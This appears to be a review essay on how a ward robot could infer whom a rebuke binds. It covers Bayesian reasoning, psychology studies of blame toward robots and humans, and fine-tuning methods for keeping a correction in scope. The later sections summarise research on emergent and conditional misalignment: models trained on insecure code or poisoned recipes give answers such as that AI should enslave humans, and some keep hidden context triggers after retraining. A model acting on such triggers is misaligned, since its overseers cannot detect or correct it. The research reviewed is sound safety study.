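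Partington and colleagues conclude that people start with a preference for inclusive rules, perhaps because they have learned that norms usually apply widely. They also mention that people might give an inclusive rule extra weight whenever it fits the evidence. If the share of inclusive answers is read as a degree of belief, a fixed starting preference can't fully explain the results. To produce the adults' answers, it would have to favour the inclusive rule by about 240 to 1 in the 20% version but only about 2 to 1 in the 80% version. Group size influenced people's answers, but much less than the formula requires. Some people may have doubted that the video showed a random sample of offenders, a possibility that matters a great deal for robots.

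### One rebuke and three possible subjects

Suppose that 20 robots and 80 people work in a building, and that the nurse rebukes robot 7 for taking a mug. Von Wright's subject slot specifies whom the rule binds, which could be this robot, all robots or everyone. These three options start out equally likely.

Suppose first that somebody picks an offender at random from the agents that the rule binds, and the pick is robot 7. This was certain if the rule binds only robot 7, but the chance was 1 in 20 if it binds all robots and 1 in 100 if it binds everyone. The rebuke therefore supports the three candidates in the ratio 100 : 5 : 1.

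| Subject of the rule | Agents bound | Probability after one rebuke | After a second rebuke of robot 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| This robot | 1 | 94.3% | 99.7% |
| All robots | 20 | 4.7% | 0.2% |
| Everyone | 100 | 0.9% | 0.01% |

If the second rebuke had gone to robot 12 instead, it would have ruled out "this robot" and left odds of 25 to 1 for "all robots" over "everyone".

Now suppose that robot 7 records only the rebukes that people direct at it. The offender in its record will then be robot 7 with probability 1 under all three candidate rules, so the likelihoods are equal and each candidate keeps its probability of one-third. A hundred more rebukes would make the robot surer that it mustn't take mugs, but its beliefs about who else mustn't take them would stay as they were at the start.

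This second situation is the usual one for a robot. People rebuke whoever is misbehaving in front of them, and a robot that learns from correction stores what people say about its own actions. For example, the ownership robot built by Tan and colleagues learned from a rebuke not to throw away a user's belongings. They acknowledge that it can learn only norms for its own actions, and leave "agent-general norms" for later work. Every verdict in its database is about something the robot did or was about to do, so the database contains no comparison between agents.

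Applying the size principle to such a log would be a serious mistake. After three rebukes, the probability of "only this robot" would exceed 99.9%, simply because robot 7's log covers only robot 7. If all 20 robots were rebuked this way, each would assign near certainty to the rule binding it alone, and at least 19 of them would be wrong.

Combining the 20 logs would remove that error, since a rule for one robot can't explain rebukes of twenty. It still wouldn't show whether the rule binds people, because the logs could only contain rebukes of robots, even if nurses told off their colleagues every day. The size principle would nevertheless favour "all robots" over "everyone" by 5²⁰ to 1, about 95 trillion to 1.

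Even when offenders are properly sampled, group size distinguishes the candidates only to the extent that their sizes differ. Suppose the building has 20 robots and 25 porters, and 10 of the porters are robots and 15 are people. If robot 7 is one of the porters, one rebuke to it favours "all robots" over "all porters" by just 25 to 20. Partington and colleagues leave such overlapping categories for future research. In their experiments, every islander was either a Hibble or a Glerk.

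### What would break the tie

The robot needs evidence about other agents. What it can learn from watching them depends on whom it sees and on how the nurse reacts. The next table starts from equal probabilities and assumes that the nurse objects to half of the violations she sees, and never to an act that the rule allows:

| What robot 7 observes | This robot | All robots | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
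| Only its own rebuke | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| A person takes a mug four times in front of the nurse, who says nothing | 48% | 48% | 3% |
| Another robot does so four times, and she says nothing | 89% | 6% | 6% |
| She rebukes another robot once | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| She rebukes a person once | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Seeing people take mugs without being rebuked is evidence against "everyone", but it doesn't help the robot choose between "this robot" and "all robots". To do that, the robot has to see how the nurse treats another robot, which may never happen if each ward has only one. If a cleaner takes the mugs, the nurse may say nothing because clearing up is the cleaner's job, and the rule might still bind visitors and doctors. Her silence is also evidence only if she saw what happened. A robot that counted her silence as approval even when she was out of the room would soon conclude that the rule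 bound nobody else.

The wording of a rebuke can quickly show whom it binds. "Robots don't do that" refers to a class, and "we don't do that here" refers to a community and a place. Partington and colleagues review research showing that children generalise more from statements about a whole group than from statements about particular members, and that they may take a description such as "Hibbles don't eat red berries" as a rule. But statements about whole groups are hard to quantify, because people accept some of them even when they are true of few members. In preliminary studies of how people learn about cause and effect, general statements influenced adults and children without overriding the other evidence they had.

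"Robots don't do that" leaves open whether people may, just as "adults can stay up late" doesn't exclude children, though most listeners would infer that it does. "We don't do that here" is harder to interpret. The nurse may be counting the robot among "us", in which case the rule presumably binds her colleagues as well, or she may be telling an outsider how the staff behave and expecting the outsider to do the same. Either way, the phrase is evidence that the rule doesn't apply only to this robot, and probably that it doesn't apply only to robots.

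A bare "Don't!" shouldn't count as evidence that a rule binds only the robot addressed just because it mentions nobody else. Grice's argument, that a speaker who meant a wider rule could have stated it, has some force for the rule's objects, which the speaker has to name. It works badly for the rule's subject, because an English imperative is addressed to the listener and has no place for anyone else. To include the other robots, the nurse would have had to use a different kind of sentence while trying to stop a robot from taking her mug.

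If the nurse gives a reason, the robot can look for other agents to which the reason applies. If she doesn't, the robot could distinguish the three candidates by asking "May another robot take it?" and "May a visitor?" If another robot may take it, the rebuke binds only this robot. If another robot may not but a visitor may, the rebuke binds all robots. A visitor is a better test than the cleaner, who might have special permission.

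If the robot can't break the tie through observation or conversation, it falls back on its initial assumptions. Hare's argument is a reason to give "only this robot" a low starting probability wherever the rebuke seems to express a norm, unless robot 7 differs from the others in some way that could matter. It is risky to infer "everyone" from the inclusive tendency that Partington and colleagues found, because their groups differed only in name and appearance and their rules concerned ribbons and hats. A robot differs from a nurse in far more ways, and whether people judge robots by human norms at all is a separate empirical question.

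Agreement among people is another source of evidence about how far a norm reaches. Ayars and Nichols (2020), in *Rational learners and metaethics*, report several experiments in which people used consensus about a moral claim to infer whether it was universally true or true only relative to some group or point of view. Those who rejected universal truth still regarded highly unusual positions as mistaken. A robot rebuked by a nurse could similarly check whether other nurses on the ward and in other buildings raise the same objection. If they all do, the objection probably reflects more than one person's preference or one ward's custom.

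But "universally true" in these experiments describes where a claim holds, not whom a norm binds. Everyone in every hospital might agree that robots mustn't take mugs from a ward desk. That would be excellent evidence for the rule, but the rule would apply only to robots, so a human cleaner could still clear the desk.

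## Do people hold robots to human norms, and do they treat all robots as one?

If people apply their own norms to robots, a nurse who tells a robot not to take a mug probably thinks that nobody else should take it either. If they have separate norms for machines, her rule is more likely to bind only robots. And if they regard all robots as much the same, she is unlikely to mean only this robot. Psychologists have compared norms for people and robots mostly by describing imaginary accidents. They have studied whether people hold one machine's faults against other machines mostly with chatbots and algorithms. These studies don't closely resemble a rebuke on a ward, but they can help set a robot's initial assumptions about whom a rebuke binds.

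### What a robot should do, and how much people blame it

*Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015) was the first paper to compare people's moral judgments about humans and robots. In its dilemma, four miners are on a runaway train that is about to crash into a wall. A repairman, or a repair robot, can switch the train to a side rail, where it will kill one miner instead of four. In two online experiments with 316 people, participants expected the robot more strongly than the human to sacrifice the one miner, and blamed the robot more than the human for not doing so. According to *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, participants blamed humans considerably more for switching the train than for doing nothing, but blamed robots almost as much for doing nothing as for switching it.

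People express a norm when they say what an agent should do. Blame comes after the agent acts, and it also depends on what the agent knew, what it intended and whether it had an excuse. The nurse may think that neither the robot nor the cleaner should take Casey's mug, but blame the cleaner less because the cleaner thought Casey had gone home.

Later studies support the difference in blame better than the difference in norms. Malle and Scheutz's *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* reports three further studies in which people blamed robots more for inaction than for action, and humans more for action than for inaction. Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz's *Blaming the Reluctant Robot* reports similar patterns of blame in Japan and the United States.

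Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, put the same dilemma to 1,002 American adults, each of whom judged one of four agents:

| Whom participants judged | Switching the train is permissible | The agent should do it |
|---|---|---|
| A repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| A repair robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| A repair robot that engineers had programmed | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| The engineers, for programming the robot to do it | 62.9% | 65.3% |

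The repairman and the robot did not differ significantly on either question. The 5.6-point gap in "should" is in the same direction as the 2015 result, but with about 250 people per condition, the data are compatible with anything from a 13-point gap in that direction to a 2-point gap in the other. The study didn't measure blame, so it doesn't contradict the earlier findings about blame.

Chen and Xie's summary of the research by Malle and others, up to 2025, is consistent with this. When a death is a side effect of saving others, people expect much the same of humans and robots, but they make allowances for a human that they don't make for a robot. Chen and Xie also cite evidence that when killing someone is the means of saving others, people more often want a robot than a human to do it. But the evidence is inconsistent. PsyPost's *New scientific findings highlight the complexity of moral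 judgments of AI agents* describes an experiment in which people disapproved of pushing someone off a bridge to save five others, whether a human or an AI decided to do it.

Mentioning the engineers reduced approval of the robot's action by about ten percentage points, although the action was the same. The nurse's complaint on the ward is ambiguous in a similar way. If she is thinking of the company that sent the robot, she may be objecting to what that company allows its machines to do, and the norm she has in mind may bind the company.

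Equal percentages also don't show that any one person applies the same rule to both agents. Each participant judged only one agent, so nobody could say that the robot may switch the train but the repairman may not. Some people may be stricter with robots and others with humans, and these differences could cancel out in the percentages. To find out, researchers would have to ask the same people about both agents.

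### Why harsher blame is weak evidence of a separate norm

Outside the train dilemma, findings differ even on which agent people blame more. In *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors* (2021), a human or a robot advised someone facing a moral dilemma. When the advice was to do nothing, the robot's average blame rating was 5.26 and the human's was 3.39. The data were about 70 times as likely if the type of adviser mattered as if it didn't. When the advice was to act, the ratings were 4.16 for the robot and 3.30 for the human, and the evidence for a difference was inconclusive.

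*Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021) found nearly the opposite. People judged a robot's act about as wrong as a human's but blamed the robot somewhat less in three of four conditions. A harmful outcome also lowered blame on the robot, though a worse outcome tends to raise blame on a human. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* reviews several such conflicts and concludes that the evidence is mixed and seems to depend strongly on context.

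The robot therefore shouldn't treat a sharp tone as a sign that a rule is only for robots. It should also be careful about what it infers when the nurse says nothing to a colleague. In the earlier calculation, her silence about a person taking four mugs reduced the probability that the rule binds everyone from 33% to 3%, but this assumed that she objects to half of the violations she sees, whoever commits them. If she objects to only one in ten of her colleagues' violations, four silences are quite likely even if the rule binds everyone (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66), and the probability falls only to 25%. If she is more patient with machines than with people, her silence about another robot is likewise weaker evidence that the rule doesn't apply to it.

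People tend to blame robots for inaction, which is a reason not to apply a prohibition too widely. If a robot stands by in an emergency because of a rule about mugs, people may well blame it.

### Everyday rules, roles and appearances

A robot that takes somebody's mug breaks a rule without facing the conflict between duties in a runaway-train dilemma. Meier, Wylie and Laham studied norm violations more directly in *Who's to Blame?*. Participants read about humans and machines that broke or followed norms in settings such as automated driving, medicine and military decision-making. In the first two studies, people blamed agents more for breaking a norm, and this effect did not differ between humans and machines. In the third, the more they blamed one agent, the less they blamed the other, whether it was a human or a machine. Meier and colleagues conclude that people hold machines to the same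 moral standards as humans when they see the machines as autonomous.

This supports the "everyone" reading, but other research conflicts with it. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* reports that when Shank and DeSanti used real examples of AI breaking moral norms, people judged the AI significantly less harshly than they judged humans. Driving, medicine and war are also not everyday matters. *Equal Partners, Prioritized Lives?* includes more ordinary norms. In scenarios about sacrificing some agents to save others, children aged 5 and 6 considered how the humans or robots had behaved earlier. When that behaviour concerned social conventions, the children rated saving humans and robots as similarly appropriate. When it concerned morals, they thought it more appropriate to save an immoral human than an immoral robot. The difference between these two patterns was not statistically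 significant, and the children were judging whom to save, not whether a robot may break a convention. The study is therefore at most weak evidence that children apply conventions to robots and humans alike.

Robots and people in the same role can also have different permissions. *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* describes research on nurses in which people accepted a human's decision to medicate a patient by force, but not a machine's, even when the circumstances and consequences were identical. Yet they allowed both human and robot nurses to disobey an order that might violate a patient's autonomy. So whether a rule applies specifically to robots in a role may depend on the act. The result on forced medication is probably a poor guide to the coffee mug rule, which doesn't involve forcing a patient to do anything. It could matter more for a robot that learns not to wake patients or block their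 way.

People sometimes allow humans more latitude than robots. *Innocence over utilitarianism* reports eight experiments, with 3,752 participants in total, about a rescuer who can save either one innocent victim or two people who caused the accident. People judged a robot more favourably if it saved the innocent person, which complicates the idea from 2015 that people want robots to save as many lives as possible. According to *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited*, people accepted either choice from a human lifeguard, so a robot that watched a lifeguard make an acceptable choice could be wrong to assume that it may do the same.

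Rank and duty affect blame too. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* states one such result in its title. It also describes an earlier study in which a drone could either launch a strike that put a child at risk or cancel it and risk a terrorist attack. People blamed a human pilot far more for cancelling the strike than for launching it, but blamed artificial agents about equally for either decision. Perhaps they saw the pilot, but not the machine, as a soldier under orders. If so, robot 7 can't infer what people expect of it just from what they expect of human porters.

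People don't judge all robots alike either. *An Explorative Comparison of Blame Attributions* describes an online version of the train dilemma in which participants saw pictures of a human, a humanoid robot or a mechanical robot. They blamed the mechanical robot more for leaving the train on its course, but blamed the human and the humanoid robot more for redirecting it. A robot's backstory can matter too. Georgiou, Flanagan and colleagues (2025) found that people attributed more moral knowledge to robots with emotional backstories than to other robots. A hospital nurse who works with both humanoid and box-shaped delivery robots might therefore judge them differently, even if they run the same software.

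The starting probability that an ordinary rule applies to everyone should be only moderate, because studies of norm violations have conflicting findings on whether people judge machines as they judge humans. It should be lower when an act involves power over a patient, or when the objection depends on something that only robots have.

### Does one robot's fault count against the others?

In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025) tested whether one assistant's misconduct changes what people think of others like it, an effect they call moral spillover. Participants read about an assistant who deliberately downloaded malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind with work. Colleagues suffered as a result. In a neutral version, the assistant downloaded ordinary software by the standard procedure.

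In Study 1, with 720 participants, the unnamed assistant was either "an AI-based chatbot assistant" or a human personal assistant. Participants then rated how likely both that assistant and its group, chatbot assistants or human personal assistants, were to do various immoral things, such as breaking the law after an authority figure had told them not to. They also answered questions about good deeds and about how much moral concern the assistant and the group deserved.

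Study 2, with 684 participants, used the same story but called the assistant Ezal. Manoli and colleagues had chosen the name in a pilot study because people found it neither strongly human nor strongly machine-like. This time the groups were "AIs, in general" and "humans, in general", and everyone rated both. The table shows the average ratings for immoral behaviour, on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Assistant in the story | Rating of the assistant: neutral → immoral story | Group | Rating of the group: neutral → immoral story |
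|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot (Study 1) | 2.63 → 4.53 | Chatbot assistants | 2.74 → 3.93 |
| Human (Study 1) | 2.67 → 5.30 | Human assistants | 2.67 → 3.49 |
| AI called Ezal (Study 2) | 2.38 → 5.17 | AIs in general | 2.51 → 3.61 |
| Human called Ezal (Study 2) | 2.70 → 5.58 | Humans in general | 4.05 → 4.15 |

In Study 1, the immoral story worsened people's view of both groups, by 1.19 points for chatbots and 0.82 for human assistants. The difference between the two was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). In Study 2, the AI's misconduct still worsened ratings of AIs in general, while the human's had no detectable effect on ratings of humans in general. Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard.

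Participants evidently didn't treat all AIs as one, though. The rating of the AI in the story always rose much more than the rating of its group. In Study 2, the ratings rose by 2.79 and 1.10 points respectively. They should have risen about equally if people had thought of AIs as a single agent. Likewise, the nurse may trust robot 12 a little less after robot 7 takes her mug, but still distinguish between them.

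"Double standard" also refers to the change in people's opinions rather than their final level. After the immoral story, people still thought AIs in general less likely to behave badly (3.61) than humans in general (4.15). Their opinion of humans was much lower from the start, so reading about one more bad assistant may have done little to change it. Manoli and colleagues suggest that people have too little experience of AIs to have settled views about them, and see AIs as more alike than humans are. If lack of experience is the cause, spillover may weaken as staff get used to working with several robots.

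Manoli and colleagues changed three things at once in Study 2, so it is hard to say why spillover among humans disappeared. They named the assistant, widened the groups and asked each participant about both groups. The wider groups seem a likely cause, since "humans in general" have much less in common than "personal assistants", who share a job. The experiments did not compare pairs of robots of the same model, pairs of different robots, and pairs of a robot and a chatbot, though that comparison would help most on a ward.

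Studies of ordinary errors, as opposed to deliberate wrongdoing, have found a similar pattern. Manoli and colleagues describe 13 experiments by Longoni and others, with more than 3,000 participants, about mistakes in government welfare programmes. An algorithm's failure changed people's view of other algorithms more than a human's failure changed their view of other humans. *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* (2026) reports four experiments, in different contexts, in which people also generalised more from an AI's error than from a comparable human error, apparently because they thought of AI as inflexible and unable to learn from its mistakes.

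### Does the nurse expect other robots to know?

The spillover studies concern what people expect other machines to do. Whether people expect a lesson taught to one robot to reach another is a separate question, and it depends on what they think robots share. The nurse may hold any of these beliefs about robots 7 and 12:

| Her belief | After robot 7 takes a mug, does she expect the same of robot 12? | After she rebukes robot 7, does she expect robot 12 to leave mugs alone? |
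|---|---|---|
| They run the same program but have separate memories | Yes | No |
| They share a memory and learn from rebukes | Yes | Yes |
| They share a memory, but robots don't learn from rebukes | Yes | No |
| Robot 7 is faulty and robot 12 is not | No | Yes, as it would have done anyway |

Moral spillover is evidence about the middle column, but the first three beliefs all predict spillover, so it can't show which of them she holds. Manoli and colleagues asked how likely other AIs were to behave badly, but not whether those AIs would know about the incident or learn from a colleague's objection to it.

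People can let their judgment of one person spill over to another without expecting the two to learn together. Manoli and colleagues cite a study in which people held a criminal's biological relatives morally responsible for the crime. But someone who distrusts a burglar's brother doesn't suppose that correcting the burglar also teaches the brother.

The explanation in *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* makes it even harder to read a rebuke as a lesson for every robot. If people generalise from an AI's error because they think AI can't learn from mistakes, those who most readily suspect robot 12 may also least expect robot 7 to remember what they said. They might say "Don't do that!" only to stop the arm. They would have no wish about what other robots should learn from it, because it wouldn't have occurred to them that robots could learn.

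Blaming all robots for what one robot did is not evidence that a person wants a correction given to one robot to apply to all of them. A nurse might think that the robots share a memory, and so expect robot 12 to have heard about her mug, but still think that the night staff should decide what happens to theirs. Another nurse might assume that each robot learns separately and be delighted to find that she doesn't have to repeat herself twenty times.

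A simple experiment could separate these possibilities. Participants would rebuke one robot, then meet another of the same model or a different one. They would say how likely the second robot is to do the same thing, whether they think it knows what they told the first, and whether they would want it to know. The spillover studies measured something close to the first of these, but for AIs as a group. The third would be more useful to a designer deciding whether to pass on the nurse's correction.

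## Does a correction stay within its scope when a neural network learns it?

Most of the methods described so far leave a readable record. If the ward robot stores rounds → F(clear), an engineer can see that the prohibition depends on rounds and change "rounds" to "rounds or visiting hours".

A developer can instead train the correction into a neural network by fine-tuning, which is further training of a network that already works. A program adjusts the network's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, until the desired outputs become more probable on a set of examples. The robot may then leave mugs alone during rounds, but no line of code states that condition. The norm's scope is the set of inputs on which the network now behaves differently, and an engineer can discover it only by trying inputs.

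The scope can also grow by accident, because the same weights process every input. An adjustment that makes the robot less likely to take a mug from the desk at nine may also change what it does with a plate in the kitchen at noon. If the examples include no plates, nothing in the training prevents this.

### Feedback that applies only sometimes

Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024), in *RLVF*, stated this problem clearly for language models. Their example is a user who says "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss." A model that learns this may also stop using emojis with the user's friends. They call this overgeneralisation, and their method, C3PO, tries to prevent it by training on requests where the feedback doesn't apply as well as on those where it does. For instance, if a user wants Python coding questions answered with code alone, the method collects three sets of requests:

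| Set | Example | Aim of the training |
|---|---|---|
| In scope | Write a basic Queue class in Python | Change the answer |
| Near scope | What good C++ libraries are there for trees? | Keep the answer |
| Out of scope | When did the Haitian revolution begin? | Keep the answer |

The language model GPT-4 lists categories of requests where the feedback might matter, and writes in-scope and near-scope requests for each category. The out-of-scope requests come from an existing collection. The model that is to learn the feedback answers all of them as it normally would, and then revises its in-scope answers to follow the feedback. Training minimises a sum of three terms:

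loss = preference loss (in scope) + λ₁ × imitation loss (out of scope) + λ₂ × imitation loss (near scope)

The preference loss falls as the model favours the revised answer over its original one more than it did before training. The imitation losses fall as the model gives higher probability to its original answers. λ₁ and λ₂ set how strongly training protects the old behaviour.

Stephan and colleagues tested this on a small model, Mistral 7B, with 100 pieces of feedback that each applied only in some contexts. The first score below measures how much better the model followed the feedback where it applied, on a scale from −1 to 1. The second measures how much its behaviour changed, in either direction, where the feedback didn't apply. The combined score is the average of the first score and one minus the second.

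| Method | Improvement in scope | Change elsewhere | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback placed in the prompt | 0.677 | 0.503 | 0.587 |
| The same, but the model first reasons about whether it applies | 0.402 | 0.246 | 0.578 |
| Training on the revised answers | 0.470 | 0.269 | 0.601 |
| The same, plus examples to preserve | 0.367 | 0.133 | 0.617 |
| Preference loss alone | 0.326 | 0.517 | 0.405 |
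| C3PO | 0.563 | 0.150 | 0.707 |

The last two rows differ only in the imitation terms, so those terms account for the drop from 0.517 to 0.150. The first row is more surprising because the prompt included the feedback as plain text and an instruction to apply it only where relevant, yet the model still changed its behaviour where the feedback wasn't relevant far more than C3PO did. Evidently, a written condition doesn't keep a correction in scope if the model is bad at checking whether the condition is met.

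C3PO also requires someone to know the scope in advance. GPT-4 wrote the in-scope and near-scope requests and judged most of the answers, so the scores partly measure agreement with GPT-4's idea of where each piece of feedback applies. Relying on that idea is reasonable when the feedback names a situation, such as emails to a boss, but GPT-4 would have to guess the scope of a nurse's "Don't do that!" If it placed the kitchen out of scope when the nurse had meant every room, the training would teach the robot to keep clearing mugs there.

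Later work has trained models on more of the wording of feedback. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) describes a model that learns to produce answers that match a given piece of feedback. This mostly worked as intended, but feedback about conciseness could start a loop in which short answers earned approval and training made the next answers shorter still, until their length collapsed. The model took the correction too far, though it did not extend it to new contexts. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that models trained on full critiques may learn to follow any critique, even a wrong one.

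### Narrow training with broad effects

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) report a much more extreme case in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws and no warning about them. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. When asked a selected set of questions unrelated to code, it also gave "misaligned" answers 20% of the time, for example that AI should enslave humans, while the original model never did.

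Training on secure code had no such effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had explicitly asked for it, for instance for teaching. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the intent behind the examples matters as well as their content. If so, it is hard to predict what a network will learn from a thousand examples of a robot leaving mugs alone. It might learn something about mugs, or to do less whenever a person is nearby.

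A ban on taking mugs is a far milder lesson than sabotage, so these results don't show that the ban would spread as far. But training examples don't have to be malicious to have broad effects. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) found some broad misalignment in a model trained only to express unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos.

Researchers dispute how robust such effects are. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced the misalignment but found it highly sensitive to minor properties of the training data. Most of the almost immediate improvement that a few good examples seemed to produce depended on the length of the answers. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, models could go back and forth between misaligned and aligned behaviour. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) varied the training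 schedule for one such task in search of a narrower result, but found no strong run that learned the task equally well and did less damage elsewhere.

### Tying a trained behaviour to a context

Developers can also try to teach a network the condition along with the behaviour. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on maths questions with answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. They wanted it to learn only the capitals, so they put "You always speak in Spanish" in front of every training example and left it out after training. The model then answered in English, still often in capitals. They suggest that the added sentence, known as an inoculation prompt, makes the Spanish unsurprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its behaviour everywhere.

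The behaviour may still return when a prompt resembles the training context. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes containing poison and the rest were harmless dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers when asked how to make a quick buck, but 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when the question specified the maritime industry. Similarly, none of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a road trip, compared with 8.7% when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

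In one sense the model had learned the condition well, since it showed nothing unusual when asked ordinary questions. But it had generalised "fish recipes" to something like "anything to do with the sea", and "poison" to bad behaviour in general. An engineer who tested a robot only in ordinary rooms could likewise miss a prohibition that had spread to every room with a desk in it.

In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) tried to draw the boundary more sharply. They tested six pairings of a model with two traits, where one trait was supposed to persist everywhere and the other to appear only on request. One model, for example, was supposed to answer in French everywhere but write in capitals only on request. Only 5% of the training examples were "clean", showing the wanted trait alone. The researchers repeated these until they made up 25% of the training,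 and paired them with varied prompts that didn't request the unwanted trait. All the other examples kept the inoculation prompt.

In all six pairings, the unwanted trait appeared less strongly than with ordinary inoculation when prompts didn't ask for it. On average, the models also kept more of the wanted trait. Repeating the clean examples without changing their prompts helped less. As in C3PO, much of the benefit came from showing the model where a behaviour should *not* appear. On average, however, the unwanted trait still appeared more strongly under those prompts than in models trained on clean examples alone.

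The unwanted trait leaked much more when some training examples showed it under the wrong prompts. When some examples lacked the trait under the prompt that requested it, leakage hardly changed, but the trait became weaker under that prompt, roughly in proportion to the number of such examples. Both mistakes matter for a prohibition. Examples of a robot refusing to clear the kitchen would spread the nurse's ban beyond its scope, and examples of the robot clearing the desk during rounds would weaken the ban in the situation it covers.

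Dymkiewicz and colleagues even tied a trait largely to a password, and wrong passwords produced it far less. But a network may attach a behaviour to a word rather than to its meaning. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used an invented token to mark the context for bad behaviour. Prompts that negated the marked condition often still triggered the behaviour, and so did English synonyms of the token, although the strength of the effect varied widely between training runs. A robot trained this way might apply the nurse's ban when it hears that rounds are over, because the sentence contains the word "rounds".

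### Written memories and when assistants use them

The alternative is to leave the weights unchanged, write the correction down and retrieve it when it seems relevant. The correction's scope then depends on how the entry is worded and how the system decides when to retrieve it.

Christie and colleagues, for example, store a paraphrase of each correction together with a vector, a list of numbers that represents the action the robot was attempting and the objects it was handling. The robot uses the vector to find relevant entries, so a correction about picking up a mug also applies to similar actions on similar objects. The vector doesn't record the time, the event or the speaker. These can limit the correction only if the paraphrase mentions them, and the language model that writes the paraphrase has instructions to remove details that are too specific to the task, so it could easily drop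 a phrase such as "during rounds".

The system in *A Few Words Go a Long Way* gives the model every rule each time, so none is left out, but the model has to determine which ones apply. One test of *CarryOn* registers profiles for two people before a request from one of them, to check that the system keeps the profiles separate.

Recent benchmarks suggest that recalling a preference is much easier for text assistants than applying it only where it fits. In *BenchPreS*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave ten models the memories of ten fictional users. Each memory included five style preferences, such as emojis, jokes or a nickname. The models then wrote formal messages, for instance to a tax official or a bank's loan officer. Human annotators had decided which preferences suited each message. The models often used preferences that didn't suit the message (one opened a loan application with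 "Hey there, Financial Wizard!"), although all ten could recall every preference.

Yoon and colleagues also tried an extra instruction to use suitable preferences and suppress the others. These are the results for the four largest models:

| Model | Unsuitable preferences used | With the extra instruction | Suitable preferences used | With the extra instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5% | 12.8% | 88.7% | 84.9% |
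| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61.2% | 40.7% | 87.6% | 84.8% |
| Claude-4.5 Sonnet | 53.0% | 14.0% | 87.9% | 84.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.0% | 21.5% | 87.3% | 86.6% |

Yoon and colleagues conclude that models treat preferences as rules that hold everywhere. This describes the default behaviour well, but the extra instruction removed most of Gemini's errors with little downside, so the model could often recognise that a joke was out of place but apparently didn't check unless told to. Reasoning did not replace the instruction, because in two families of models, the versions that reasoned before answering used more of the suitable preferences and also more of the unsuitable ones.

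These models date from 2025 or earlier, and the benchmark left out borderline cases. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) is closer to the robot's situation, because the assistant must learn from the user's reactions, and the preferences differ between contexts and change over time. It tested four memory systems with four language models and found that none could yet adapt reliably. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) includes a test of whether an assistant respects a user's explicit request to leave a preference out. Such a request is much like a permission that marks where a norm stops.

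### Weights and written rules compared

A written rule can have an exact boundary if ordinary code checks it, for example against a clock. That advantage shrinks when a language model has to judge whether the rule applies, and in the test by Stephan and colleagues, the trained model stayed within the boundary better than the prompted one. But the test used Mistral 7B, which follows instructions poorly. In *BenchPreS*, a later version of it used only half of the suitable preferences. The result might differ with the larger models, some of which improved a lot when given one extra instruction.

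Explicit storage doesn't guarantee a precise scope on robots either. When Lee and colleagues used people's real corrections to teach a robot arm a series of preferences, the methods they compared with their own got worse over time because irrelevant features accumulated in their feature lists.

Written rules are easier to reverse than trained corrections, because the ward can delete a line, whereas further training may only hide what a network has learned. Dubiński and colleagues took models trained on insecure code and trained them on up to 10,000 examples of good behaviour. The models could then pass the standard tests, but they still gave misaligned answers when a prompt contained cues related to code. A developer could make trained corrections easier to reverse by keeping each one in its own small set of added weights. Stephan and colleagues trained such sets separately and combined them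 in pairs with almost no loss. This suggests that a developer could also leave a set out, although the researchers tested only adding them.

Deleting the line doesn't help if the robot has other records that support it. *CarryOn* handled this fairly well on a real robot, which followed the new preferences in 20 of 24 subtasks after users revised how they wanted a sandwich made. In the simulations by Zhang and colleagues, old verdicts caused trouble after a requirement changed. One remedy was to delete old approvals of an action when somebody objected to it in a matching situation. This raised the score after a change from 0.351 to 0.378, compared with 0.883 for a robot that knew the true rule. The remedy doesn't delete old objections, so they stay in memory if the ward lifts a ban.

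Keeping the original observations may be safer than repeatedly rewriting a summary of them. *How Should a Home Robot Update Its Memories When Human Routines Change?* (2026) found that access to past sightings was what helped a robot search for objects, and it cites earlier evidence that a language model accumulates errors when it repeatedly rewrites its own memory. Those memories were about where things were, not what was forbidden, but a norm could lose its conditions in the same way. After a few summaries, "no clearing during rounds" might become "no clearing".

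In unforeseen cases, a rule engine does exactly what its rules imply. If nobody wrote an exception for spills, the robot does nothing while coffee spreads over the patients' notes. What a trained network does depends on which training examples the new case resembles. The result can be sensible, but the fishing trip shows that the resemblance may be superficial. A language model that reads a written rule can also apply general knowledge, such as that coffee damages paper. This is probably the best of the three options when the rule includes its reason, although the model's reasoning can lead it to set aside a rule that should have held.

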